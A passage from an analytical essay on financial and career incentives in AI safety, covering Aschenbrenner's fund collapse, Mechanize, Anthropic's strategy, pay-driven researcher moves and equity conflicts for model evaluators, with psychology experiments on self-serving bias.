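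A former strategist in the effective altruism movement objected that a fund of this size provides meaningful capital to AI. The fund first invested in listed companies such as chipmakers and power suppliers. When it bought existing shares from other investors, those companies received nothing directly, although a higher share price makes it cheaper for them to raise money. The objection became stronger as the fund grew and made private investments, including a stake in Anthropic that NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* put at $5 billion.

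The fund reported a return of 439 percent for the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder, and at its peak it had only eight employees. It had also borrowed heavily. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, Stanciuc (2026) put its leverage at about four to one. If that means four dollars of investments for each dollar of investors' money, a 17 percent fall in the investments is enough to lose investors two-thirds of their money.

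AI infrastructure shares fell sharply in July, and the fund's banks demanded more collateral. Aschenbrenner had to sell most of the fund's listed investments to Ken Griffin's firm Citadel at a discount. The fund lost about 67 percent that month, but it had gained 439 percent earlier in the year, so it was still up around 80 percent for the year. Investors who joined in June lost about two-thirds of their money.

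The fund's peak size is less certain. NDTV reported that assets fell from $45 billion at the start of July to about $10 billion, while Stanciuc put the peak at more than $20 billion. If nobody added or withdrew money, a fund that lost 67 percent and had $10 billion left would have started with about $30 billion. The $45 billion figure may include investments bought with loans.

Aschenbrenner told his clients, "We let you down this month," and promised to manage the listed portfolio without borrowing while the firm learned from what had happened. About a week after the collapse, he made a new $400 million investment. By 19 November he was discussing a relaunch with brokers and investors that would include a return to borrowing and possibly new fundraising in 2027, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The firm then had about 30 employees and was looking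 for a chief risk officer. It still managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, and had kept its Anthropic stake.

His policy views and his investments support each other. If American officials act on his warning about falling behind, they will probably encourage more spending on chips, data centres and electricity, the sectors the fund invested in. He also has a family tie to the AI industry. When the fund collapsed, he was about to marry the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

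The fund's founder probably started it mainly to make money and because he sincerely believed AI would progress rapidly. He also seems to have wanted influence, and Goldman found that technology executives and policymakers were consulting him privately. But his essay had won him an audience before the fund had any results, and he could have used that attention to start a think tank instead. There is little sign that he had stopped believing AI was dangerous, since he was still writing in 2024 that superintelligence was perilous.

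### Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do people's jobs. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and forecasts its effects. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) quoted Besiroglu as wanting a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". On its website, the company described its potential market as the wages of every worker in the world, about $60 trillion a year.

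Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor (*A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Dyos, 2025). Besiroglu argued that wages could rise in jobs that AI cannot do, and that people also have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. But rents and dividends only help people who own assets. For everyone else, his answer depends on governments sharing the gains, while the founders own part of a company that would profit from automation whether or not governments do this.

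Differences in belief explain this move better than money does. The founders had publicly doubted the usual arguments for AI catastrophe for some time before they started the company, and they expected automation to bring very large benefits. In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disagreed with them, especially about how far off AGI was and how hard the problems would be. But he found that, given their beliefs, their decision to found the company "seems highly overdetermined". They may also have hoped for profit, and someone who would like to start an AI company may find reassuring arguments unusually persuasive. But because they had already expressed their doubts publicly, it is unlikely that they invented those doubts to justify the company.

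Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, became more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more. He supported faster development partly because he wanted his older relatives to live to benefit from it, which is a personal interest rather than a financial one. He said he had passed up chances to join major labs because he thought his work at Epoch did more good.

The quarrel was partly about donors' money. Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch, and in early 2023 Epoch was raising money to cover its work until September 2025. Critics asked whether donors worried about AI would have funded that work if they had known where some of Epoch's staff would go. Defenders replied that Epoch had set out to study AI and had never promised to campaign for safety, so its donors got the research they paid for. One defender disclosed an investment in Mechanize.

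Mechanize is weak evidence that fear of AI leads people to build it, because its founders did not share that fear. It is better evidence that people who study where AI is going may notice a business opportunity.

### Anthropic and its former allies

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the main reason was safety. The founders felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take it seriously enough, and did not trust those leaders with such a powerful technology. Personal conflicts contributed too. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, who found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation but also described slights and power struggles, especially between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Several founders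 had helped build OpenAI's early GPT language models, so they were already making powerful AI before they started Anthropic.

The hope of getting rich seems a weaker explanation for Anthropic's founding. Amodei told Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, that the founders "didn't have any idea about how we would make money", and the company had a safety team before it had a product. This evidence is not conclusive, because people who expect AI to transform the economy can guess that a stake in a leading lab will be valuable even if they have no business plan.

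Anthropic considers AI dangerous but defends building it by arguing that others will build it anyway, and that if cautious people stay out, less cautious companies will lead and set the standards. On this view, a safety-minded company at the frontier can study the most capable models directly, and its success gives it a voice in policy. It can also show that a company can be both careful and profitable. Customers, recruits and governments can then demand the same care from other labs, which would have to adopt similar safety practices to compete.

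Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to prove that careful development can also be good business, and to turn safety into "something on which AI companies compete". The spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision of building AI that puts safety and people at the centre and benefits humanity as much as possible.

There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced the AI industry. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks that resemble its Responsible Scaling Policy, and policies of this type influenced later laws. But *Two Anthropics*, a post on a personal blog, raises the possibility that large labs facing similar pressure from regulators would have developed similar frameworks anyway. The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe what the industry would look like without Anthropic.

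The same post raises a more basic problem, which is that Anthropic can influence its rivals only by keeping up with them in developing technology it calls dangerous. The faster it develops that technology, the more its case depends on rivals copying its safety practices. The post adds that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic once it competes with them for revenue. That seems doubtful, since companies often copy successful competitors, though they may copy only the practices that help sell a product.

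For most of Anthropic's history, safety researchers outside the company were among its closest allies, and many of its early employees came from that group. In the months before the listing, some prominent figures broke with the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety in September.

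It isn't clear how many safety researchers share Adler's view. A company could also be more careful than its rivals and still be the most likely to cause a disaster, because it is ahead. But that explanation would not reassure the critics, who object to Anthropic being at the frontier at all.

The founders' belief that they could influence AI's development by building it, along with the quarrels at OpenAI, probably best explains the founding. They appear to still think AI is dangerous, since the prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

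Anthropic's reasons for continuing are harder to determine. A lab needs capital, customers and strong models both to influence its rivals and to make its shareholders rich, so an observer learns little about Anthropic's motives when it raises money or releases a better model. Wanting influence and wanting profit could favor different choices when caution would cost the company so much money that it might lose its place at the frontier. Even then, wanting influence gives Anthropic a reason to press ahead, because a lab that falls behind loses influence along with revenue.

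## How far does pay explain where researchers work?

Many safety researchers have to choose between a frontier lab and a university, nonprofit or government institute, most of which pay far less. Over the past two decades, AI researchers in general have moved into companies as the pay gap widened. The best computing equipment also became concentrated in those companies, so it is hard to tell how much of the move was about money. There is less evidence on safety researchers, but it suggests that pay is one of several reasons they choose where to work.

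### From universities to companies

In 2004, 21 percent of people finishing PhDs in AI took jobs in industry, and by 2020 nearly 70 percent did. These figures come from a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which used Computing Research Association data. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* adds that companies recruited only 30 to 40 percent of life-science PhDs over the same period. Companies were also hiring eight times as many AI researchers away from US computer science faculties as in 2006.

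*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) follows about 42,000 AI researchers through their careers by linking their published papers to US Census employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer other than a university, so a nonprofit such as METR would count. The records end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the much larger pay offers that followed it.

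AI researchers who left a university for industry earned 63 percent more than similar researchers who moved between universities. For scientists in general, the premium was 23 percent. Yet only about 3.4 percent of academic AI researchers were leaving each year by the early 2020s, up from 2.2 percent about a decade earlier. If that rate held and nobody came back, about 29 percent would be gone after ten years. Most academics therefore either turned down higher pay each year or never had an offer.

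Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, used a public database of scientific papers and found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. Universities can therefore lose many of their most promising people even if only a small share of researchers leaves each year.

The timing of researchers' moves to industry is some evidence of why they moved. Top industry pay began to climb steeply in the early 2010s. After 2017, the share of academics under 40 who left each year for large, long-established firms rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the share leaving for smaller or younger firms stayed at 2.6 percent. Akcigit and colleagues connect this to the transformer, a model design published in 2017 that gave an advantage to anyone with huge amounts of data and computing power. That would suggest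 researchers moved for the computing power. But large firms also pay more, and part of the increase may come from how the study sorted firms. It counted a firm as long-established only after 20 years, so Google, founded in 1998, entered that category around 2018.

### Safety researchers inside and outside the labs

There seems to be no comparable dataset for AI safety. The nearest thing is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which roughly estimates each organisation's full-time staff from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The estimates total about 600 people in technical safety research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy.

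| Employer | Technical safety staff | Policy, governance and advocacy staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | not listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | not listed |
| **These four companies** | **90** | **20** |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| METR | 31 | not listed |
| GovAI | not listed | 40 |
| **Whole field** | **about 600** | **about 500** |

On these numbers, the four companies employed about 15 percent of technical safety staff and 4 percent of the rest. The lab figures are probably too low. A commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and McAleese accepted that the labs had been growing quickly and that many of their staff work on safety part-time. The list also leaves out Anthropic's policy staff. But if the labs had twice as many technical safety staff as McAleese estimated, and the other figures were right, their share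 would still be only about a quarter.

In 2025, most people in the field worked outside the companies that paid best. This counts against the idea that pay decides everything, but less than it may seem to, because labs hire selectively and many people at nonprofits may have applied to one and been rejected. The labs have also grown a great deal since then.

Data from training programmes give a rough picture of where new researchers go to work. MATS, a 12-week programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, had taken 446 fellows by early 2026. It reports that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, about 10 percent have co-founded safety start-ups, and more than 200 work at a group of leading organisations. The group includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but also METR, the think tank RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. MATS doesn't say how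 many work at each, so the 80 percent could be mostly lab staff or mostly nonprofit staff. In an earlier survey, MATS listed three alumni who had gone to work on making AI more capable, including one on the Anthropic team that does the first and largest stage of training.

Anthropic runs a six-month fellowship. It hires more than 40 percent of the fellows full-time, according to the Longterm Wiki, a volunteer reference site. If that figure is about right, the fellowship is partly a way to assess potential employees.

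MATS pays fellows a stipend of $15,000 for 12 weeks, while the salaries labs advertised in 2025 would come to about $73,000 over the same period, excluding equity. Fellows are evidently willing to accept low pay for a while, but those who hope to work at a lab afterwards could have financial reasons for doing so too.

### Other reasons for joining a lab

Access to computing power is the best documented reason other than pay. In 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than those built by academics. In Canada, the national computing service could meet only about a fifth of academics' demand for the chips used to train models. Ahmed told a reporter that many of the researchers his team spoke to had given up lines of work because they lacked the computers or engineers to compete (quoted in beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*).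 A researcher in that position might leave for a company even if it paid no more than the university.

Some safety work can only be done at a lab. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard that putting safety measures into a commercial model is a separate job from researching them. The engineer has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or at following instructions, and an outsider has no production model to practise on.

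Lab staff also use models months ahead of those the public can buy, as Chandar and Frazier (2026), two academics who turned away from lab jobs, acknowledge in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*. Those months matter a lot to someone who wants to find out whether the newest model is dangerous. *All at One Company*, a commentary on recent moves to Anthropic, describes a researcher, apparently the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who feared that outside a lab his judgement would "inevitably start to drift". Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026. The commentary also says that many recruits gave up a more senior title to go there. This suggests that they weren't after status, but it is little evidence of whether they wanted more money, since a junior post at Anthropic may have paid more than a senior one elsewhere.

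People also join AI companies for influence. Curi (2026) reported in October, in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that elite researchers were leading a revolt inside their companies and reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that depends on a few hundred people whom rivals would hire immediately has to listen to them, which gives them leverage that outside critics lack.

Visas and job security could draw researchers toward companies or away from them. US universities and many research nonprofits are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B work visas. Companies are not, but large ones have lawyers to handle the applications, which a nonprofit with ten staff may lack. A visa holder who leaves a job usually has about 60 days to find another sponsor, which makes it risky to quit on principle. This probably affects many people, since more than half of the industry researchers studied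 by Akcigit and colleagues were born outside the US. Nonprofits that depend on short grants can seldom promise long-term jobs, while tenured professors have more job security than anyone at a lab.

Moves between labs are useful evidence because pay differs less among them. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that engineers were more likely to leave OpenAI and Google DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse, and increasingly so. All three pay very well, so salary is unlikely to explain the direction. Anthropic's culture or reputation for safety might explain it, but so might a correct guess that its shares had further to rise. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) found that labs were struggling to keep top researchers even after offering enormous pay, prestigious titles and vast computing resources. Researchers choosing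 among employers that all pay this much are likely to decide on other grounds, but they may never consider a nonprofit that cannot.

Pay may matter more to recent recruits than to early ones. Dario Amodei warned Anthropic's staff that more and more people were joining for the money and not the mission, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Someone who joined in 2021 took a risk on a start-up with no product, whereas by the summer of 2026 a recruit could expect a stock market listing within months.

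### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith explained his move in unusual detail in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. His main reason was the job itself. He thought the document on Claude's character would matter more as AI systems became more capable than people, and that his background suited him to the work. He also expected to learn a lot from seeing frontier development up close.

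He went through the objections at length:

- Anthropic might do more harm than good by speeding up the race between labs. He thought that it probably did more good, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He also thought that a person's own work could be worthwhile at a company that was harmful overall.
- People who want to slow AI down might do better outside. He replied that making AI safe matters as well as slowing it, and that a lab can help with slowing too, for example by publishing evidence of danger or supporting regulation.
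- Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. He accepted this and decided to go anyway.
- A lab might restrict what he says. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval to write about his work there, but could otherwise publish freely in his own name while keeping the communications staff informed.
- The company's culture and his own pay might change his views. He planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with him, and to live so that he could afford to leave or to see his shares fall.
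- Outsiders might read his move as an endorsement. Partly for this reason, he set out where he disagreed with the company.

The disagreements were large. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that the kind of technology Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future, and a serious chance that the company itself would play an important part in that. He wrote that building superintelligence "is not a game humanity is ready to play." He thought that no company had an adequate plan for it and that a wiser world would forbid all of them to try.

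In the post, he describes money as a danger to his judgement, not as a reason for going. People rarely say in public that they took a job for the pay, and communications staff at both employers saw the post before he published it. But he also wrote that his new employer might help to end the human species, which someone trying to please that employer would be unlikely to say. His stated reasons are probably sincere, but they don't show whether he would have gone for half the money, and he may not know himself. Nobody else could have offered him the job of shaping Claude, so his choice is a poor test of whether pay would draw a researcher to a lab when similar work was available outside.

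### Does safety work inside a lab do harm?

Whether it matters that pay draws people into labs depends partly on what they do there. Remmelt Ellen argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic should be expected to do harm. He thought they could not keep up with the growing complexity of the systems other engineers were building. He also argued that their methods help turn models into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building such abilities. In his view, a company under competitive pressure can reassign its safety staff to commercial work or dismiss them, and their presence makes the company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealists and lobby politicians.

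Ellen also thought that working long hours among people on the same generous pay was bad for a researcher's judgement.

An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that a lab job could be the best career step for some readers, even outside the safety teams. Another reader argued that if a safety-minded person turns the job down, somebody less concerned will take it, and the lab will build the same model with fewer employees who worry about safety. That reader thought engineers who build the models might do the most good, because they know more about what the company is doing and are harder to dismiss as people whose job is to worry.

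The replacement argument is weaker than it looks. If a lab can easily find someone nearly as good, a recruit does little harm by joining, but also adds little to the useful research that people cite as a reason to join. The remaining reason is the influence of one more concerned employee. Ellen replied that people should think about the whole community's choice, not one person's. If advisers stopped recommending lab jobs and hundreds of people refused them, the labs would lose skilled workers and some of their good reputation.

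In about early 2024, Ellen complained that no lab researcher had yet blown the whistle, and the other reader expected that some would once the danger was real. Events since then have partly supported the other reader. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon announced in September that he had resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction. Lab chief executives then called for a slowdown, which drew more attention. Coxon's warning probably reached more people because he had worked at Anthropic. Money doesn't seem to have kept him there, since he left about ten weeks before the listing and would normally have forfeited any unvested shares.

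Ellen's argument is strongest for work that makes a product easier to sell, and weakest for research that a lab publishes and others can use. It seems unlikely that all safety work inside labs is harmful, but a high salary gives researchers a reason not to look closely at which kind they are doing.

### How to find out what pay does

The best evidence would come from people who had several offers at once. If a researcher turns down a lab for a nonprofit that pays $200,000 less, she has shown that the nonprofit's advantages are worth at least that much to her. Employers and training programmes could collect such cases without publishing names. Chandar and Frazier are two public examples of people who stayed out of the labs, but people who refuse lab jobs on principle are much more likely to write about it than people who take them for the money.

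Pay rises at nonprofits would provide a second test. METR's advertised salaries overlap with the cash part of lab pay, so if cash is what matters, METR should lose fewer people to labs than a similar nonprofit that pays less. A better test would be for a funder to raise salaries at one group of organisations, give a second group more computing power and early access to models, and leave salaries unchanged at a third. If the group given computing power and model access kept its staff and the group given higher salaries did not, pay would be the smaller problem. One difficulty with raising salaries, which Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026) points out for universities, is that the money to compete with technology companies might come from the same billionaires who back those companies.

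Surveys of people who leave labs would help if they were anonymous and asked about particular choices. It is harder to answer "Would you have stayed at your last job for another $100,000 a year?" with a vague appeal to principle than "Why did you leave?"

Anthropic's listing will also provide a test once the lock-up ends for most employees. Some will then have enough money to live on for the rest of their lives, and those whose grants have fully vested will lose little except future pay if they leave. If many of these people move to nonprofits or government, they had probably been staying for the shares. If they stay at about the same rate as before, the work, the colleagues or the influence probably matters more to them. A fair comparison would need to account for seniority, since people with fully vested grants have usually worked there longest.

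Without such evidence, a reasonable guess is that pay matters a good deal to AI researchers in general and somewhat less to those who chose safety before it paid well. It probably has the most effect on undecided researchers, since someone who thinks a lab and a nonprofit are about equally useful has little reason to turn down several times the income at the lab.

### What happens to those who stay outside

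A nonprofit that loses a senior researcher also loses the person who could train her replacement. Training a research leader takes years, although a donor can replace a lost salary in a month. MATS's interviewees described many talented beginners and too few experienced people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, so organisations hire only people who need almost no supervision, even when they have money to hire more.

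Whole groups can disappear this way. McAleese's list includes an alignment group at New York University that closed in 2024 after its head, Sam Bowman, went to Anthropic.

Policy research is also losing people to AI companies. According to 新智元, the economist Chad Jones joined the Anthropic Institute in June, while on leave from Stanford, to work on AI and growth. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, also joined Anthropic in 2026. Governments will want advice on how AI affects jobs and wages, and some of the people best able to give it now work for a company with a stake in the answer. They may give the same advice as before, but governments that want an independent opinion have fewer people to ask.

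Outsiders need skill, computing power and access to check what labs say about their own models, and a lab can hire away the skilled people while it controls the access. Chandar and Frazier fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern the labs. Akcigit and colleagues found that, three years after moving, AI researchers who had left universities for industry wrote 64 percent fewer papers a year than those who had moved between universities. Safety teams at some labs publish a lot, so the drop may be smaller for researchers who join them.

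Those who stay may also become more careful about what they say. Carlsmith acknowledged this drawback of concentrating so many safety researchers at Anthropic, and the way the field hires probably makes it worse. MATS found that employers rely most on recommendations from trusted people who have worked with the candidate. Many of the mentors who could provide these recommendations work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so a young researcher who attacks a lab in public may offend both a future employer and the person she needs as a reference.

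## Does owning shares bias the people who judge whether a model is safe?

An evaluator who owns shares in the lab whose model she is testing has a financial reason to hope the model passes. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether this incentive changes what evaluators at AI companies conclude. But some of the people concerned have debated this in public, and psychologists have run experiments on auditors, forensic experts and students who faced similar pressures.

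### Scholl's argument

In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, Adam Scholl proposed that AI companies pay cash to the staff responsible for warning of danger, because those with equity could lose huge sums by giving such warnings. He complained that the companies were failing at something far more basic than the elaborate safety schemes discussed in much of the early debate about AI risk, such as building systems that would only answer questions.

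Commenters thought that the people who judge a model's safety were a small part of each company, mainly leaders, safety staff and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Job advertisements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggested that even these staff received equity.

Scholl's argument is strongest for dangers that would not cost the company money. Shareholders could lose more from a scandal a week after release than from a short delay, so they have a reason to want evaluators to catch faults that would cause one. But someone who evaluates catastrophic risks mostly looks for harms that are unlikely, far off or likely to fall on outsiders. If she wrongly clears a model that poses such risks, her shares may do well for years.

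Some commenters saw an advantage in evaluators owning shares, because a warning is more convincing when the person giving it stands to lose money, and colleagues may listen more readily to someone with the same financial stake. A reader of Carlsmith's announcement thought this could work inside a company, where an evaluator could tell colleagues "we're in the same boat". But the reader doubted it would persuade the public, because many people assume that companies talk about extinction to advertise their products.

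If evaluators own shares, a warning from them is stronger evidence of danger, but an all-clear is weaker evidence of safety, and labs rely on the all-clear when deciding whether to release a model. One commenter also replied that a company should act on the estimated risk, preferably under rules set in advance, regardless of how much the estimate cost the evaluator. The person who raised the objection still thought that labs should pay evaluators in cash.

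### Why Carlsmith took the shares

In November 2025, Scholl told Joe Carlsmith in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that someone helping to shape Claude's character should, as a basic precaution, have no large financial stake in whether further training or deployment went ahead. Carlsmith also owned shares in other companies likely to profit from AI. Scholl said that people who influence risk assessments should ideally sell those too, but he worried more about shares in their own employer, because they can affect the value of those shares much more.

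Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, especially for a decision as large as dropping out of the race. He thought the problem was worst among leaders, who have the most shares and influence. He accepted that refusing equity would do much to solve it in his own case. Refusing would also let outsiders see that he held no shares, though he cared more about whether he was actually biased.

He took the equity anyway, partly for altruistic reasons. He guessed that many people sympathetic to effective altruism should be glad that some Anthropic employees, including leaders and safety staff, had accepted theirs, though this depended on how much they donated and to whom. He said he also wanted to be able to change careers, pay for his own projects and perhaps raise children.

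Carlsmith was also unsure what rule he would be promoting if he refused the shares. If only safety staff gave up their shares and got nothing in return, some good researchers who care about both safety and money might work on making models more capable instead.

These are reasons for wanting the money, and Carlsmith did not present them as evidence that it would not affect his judgement. He planned to keep thinking about the conflict and to give up the equity if his role or the wider situation made that seem right. But he will have more to lose when he makes that decision, because Anthropic's value roughly quadrupled between February 2026 and its listing in November. However, he published many of his main views about AI risk before he joined, so readers can check whether they have changed.

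### One employee's defence

An Anthropic employee who already held equity answered Scholl too. This person accepted the conflict on the grounds that it hardly affected their decisions and that the money could do a lot of good. They gave several reasons for thinking so:

- They had argued inside Anthropic for things that would cost it money, and could not recall ever thinking about their shares while doing so.
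- If the value of their equity steered their behaviour, they would have put much more effort into reducing their taxes.
- They had found it easy to decide to pledge half of their equity to charity.
- A person's social and professional surroundings distort their judgement far more. Choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily matters ten times as much as owning equity.
- Colleagues had pledged so much to similar causes that this person already had "99% as much of an altruistic incentive" for Anthropic to succeed, whatever they did with their own shares.

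Another reader objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders could reasonably doubt the account. They said many things biased them, including having a secure, high-status job and not wanting to hurt people's feelings, but they felt "quite sure" that their shares were only a tiny part of the bias.

A shareholder's sincere denial of bias should do little to change an observer's mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 percent of unbiased people would say they had never noticed their shares influencing them, and that 85 percent of biased people would say the same. An observer who thought the chance of bias was 50 percent before hearing the denial should then lower it to 47 percent.

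The point about tax is not much better as evidence. Saving tax takes deliberate effort but bias doesn't, so someone who doesn't bother to save tax may still be a little too quick to believe good news about their company. The pledge is stronger evidence because it cost the employee something. It suggests that they care less about private wealth than most people, so they are probably less likely to approve a model they know to be dangerous to get rich. But we can't infer much from it about how they would interpret an ambiguous test.

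### What a pledge does to the stake

Suppose an employee with $10 million of shares, as in the earlier example, finds a safety problem that will cut the company's value by 5 percent, about half of what Anthropic's shares lost in the days after their first close. The table compares what she and her charities would lose if she had made no pledge and if she had made the largest matched pledge open to longer-serving or newer staff.

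| | No pledge | Half pledged, 3:1 match | Quarter pledged, 1:1 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares she keeps | $10 million | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| Shares for her charities | none | $20 million | $5 million |
| Her own loss | $500,000 | $250,000 | $375,000 |
| Her charities' loss | none | $1 million | $250,000 |

With the 3:1 match, the pledge halves her private loss, but the total loss rises from $500,000 to $1.25 million. Whether her conflict of interest grows or shrinks depends on how much she cares about the charities. If a dollar for them matters to her w times as much as a dollar of her own, the fall feels like a loss of

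$250,000 + w × $1,000,000.

This equals the original $500,000 when w is 0.25. If she values a dollar to her charities at more than 25 cents of her own, the pledge increases her stake in the share price. For the newer employee, the break-even point is 50 cents. People who pledge half their wealth probably value their charities at least that much. The stake disappears only when the charities, or the funds holding the shares for them, sell the shares and put the money into something else.

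The employee who defended holding equity could reply that this overstates the effect of any one person's pledge, because she would care about the charities anyway. This is the 99 percent claim, and the arithmetic supports it. By the earlier estimate, employees' pledges and the company's matching shares came to about $76 billion, and the $20 million in the example is about 0.03 percent of that. Even if she expected only a tenth of the total to go to causes she valued, her own contribution would be about a quarter of 1 percent of that tenth. She could give up all her shares and still have more than 99 percent of her altruistic reason to want a high share price.

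But this is a poor defence against the charge of bias. A 5 percent fall in the share price would take about $3.8 billion from the charities, and an employee who cares about their work has a reason to regret that whether or not she owns shares. So does anyone outside the company who expects those donations to fund their salary or work they value. Giving up one person's shares would therefore not remove much of the altruistic conflict, which affects many more people than a list of shareholders would suggest.

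An altruistic stake is less dangerous than a selfish one in one respect. Someone who wants money to go to charity because it will help people should also care about the people a dangerous model could hurt. If she knew that a release carried a serious risk of catastrophe, the donations would not be worth it by her own standards. But when the evidence is unclear, the hope of funding good causes can bias her as much as the hope of getting rich, and she has less reason to be suspicious of it.

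### Experiments with an invented lawsuit

In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied how self-interest affects people's reading of evidence. They gave pairs of participants the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One participant played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Each privately guessed how much a real judge who had read the same material had awarded, and earned a reward for coming close. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and paid legal fees for every five minutes they took.

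Because of the reward, participants did best by guessing honestly. But *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that across these experiments the motorcyclists' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the drivers'. The judge had awarded $30,560.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 version that tested when the bias arises. Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the case, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. This suggests that people take in evidence differently once they know which conclusion would suit them, and don't merely exaggerate afterwards to get a better deal. An evaluator who receives shares when she joins a lab is in a similar position, because she knows which result would suit her before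 she sees any test.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements were again rarer when participants knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller than in the original, and one of their analyses favoured there being no effect. The researchers still considered the replication successful, and found that participants' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect on settlements.

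Babcock and colleagues also looked for a way to reduce the bias. They had 98 business students bargain over the lawsuit and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case first. Among pairs who made no list, the motorcyclists' guesses exceeded the drivers' by $21,783 on average, and 35 percent of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who made the list, the gap was $4,676 and 4 percent failed to settle. These figures are imprecise because there were only 49 pairs, but the difference is large.

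In earlier work, the same researchers had simply told participants about the bias, and this had no effect. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Resolving to be careful after reading Scholl's post may therefore do little to help an evaluator. She would probably benefit more from writing down the best reasons to think a model is dangerous before deciding that it is safe.

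Students in mock lawsuits may behave differently from experienced professionals. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found a similar bias. Autor noted that the negotiators' statements might have been strategic and that the study was not an experiment. According to Stark and Milyavsky, earlier research also found that lawyers and law students tend to be overconfident and to make self-serving judgements when they represent a client.

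### Experiments with auditors and forensic experts

Auditors are a closer comparison for AI evaluators than negotiators, who are supposed to take a side. A company pays auditors to judge its accounts impartially. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five difficult cases that the accounting rules did not settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and the rest read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the others.

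The auditors' own estimates of the correct figures also leaned towards the company that had hired them, but the difference was not statistically significant. More experienced auditors were no less affected. The experiment may understate the bias, because nobody gained anything by approving the accounts and the participants had reason to be alert to it. All had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias.

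Moore and his co-authors then tested whether people could set a bias aside when they were paid to be accurate. They recruited 112 members of the public and students to play the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. After advising their clients, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of a $14 million estimate by a panel of finance and accounting professors. Agents for sellers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and agents for buyers at $9.8 million.

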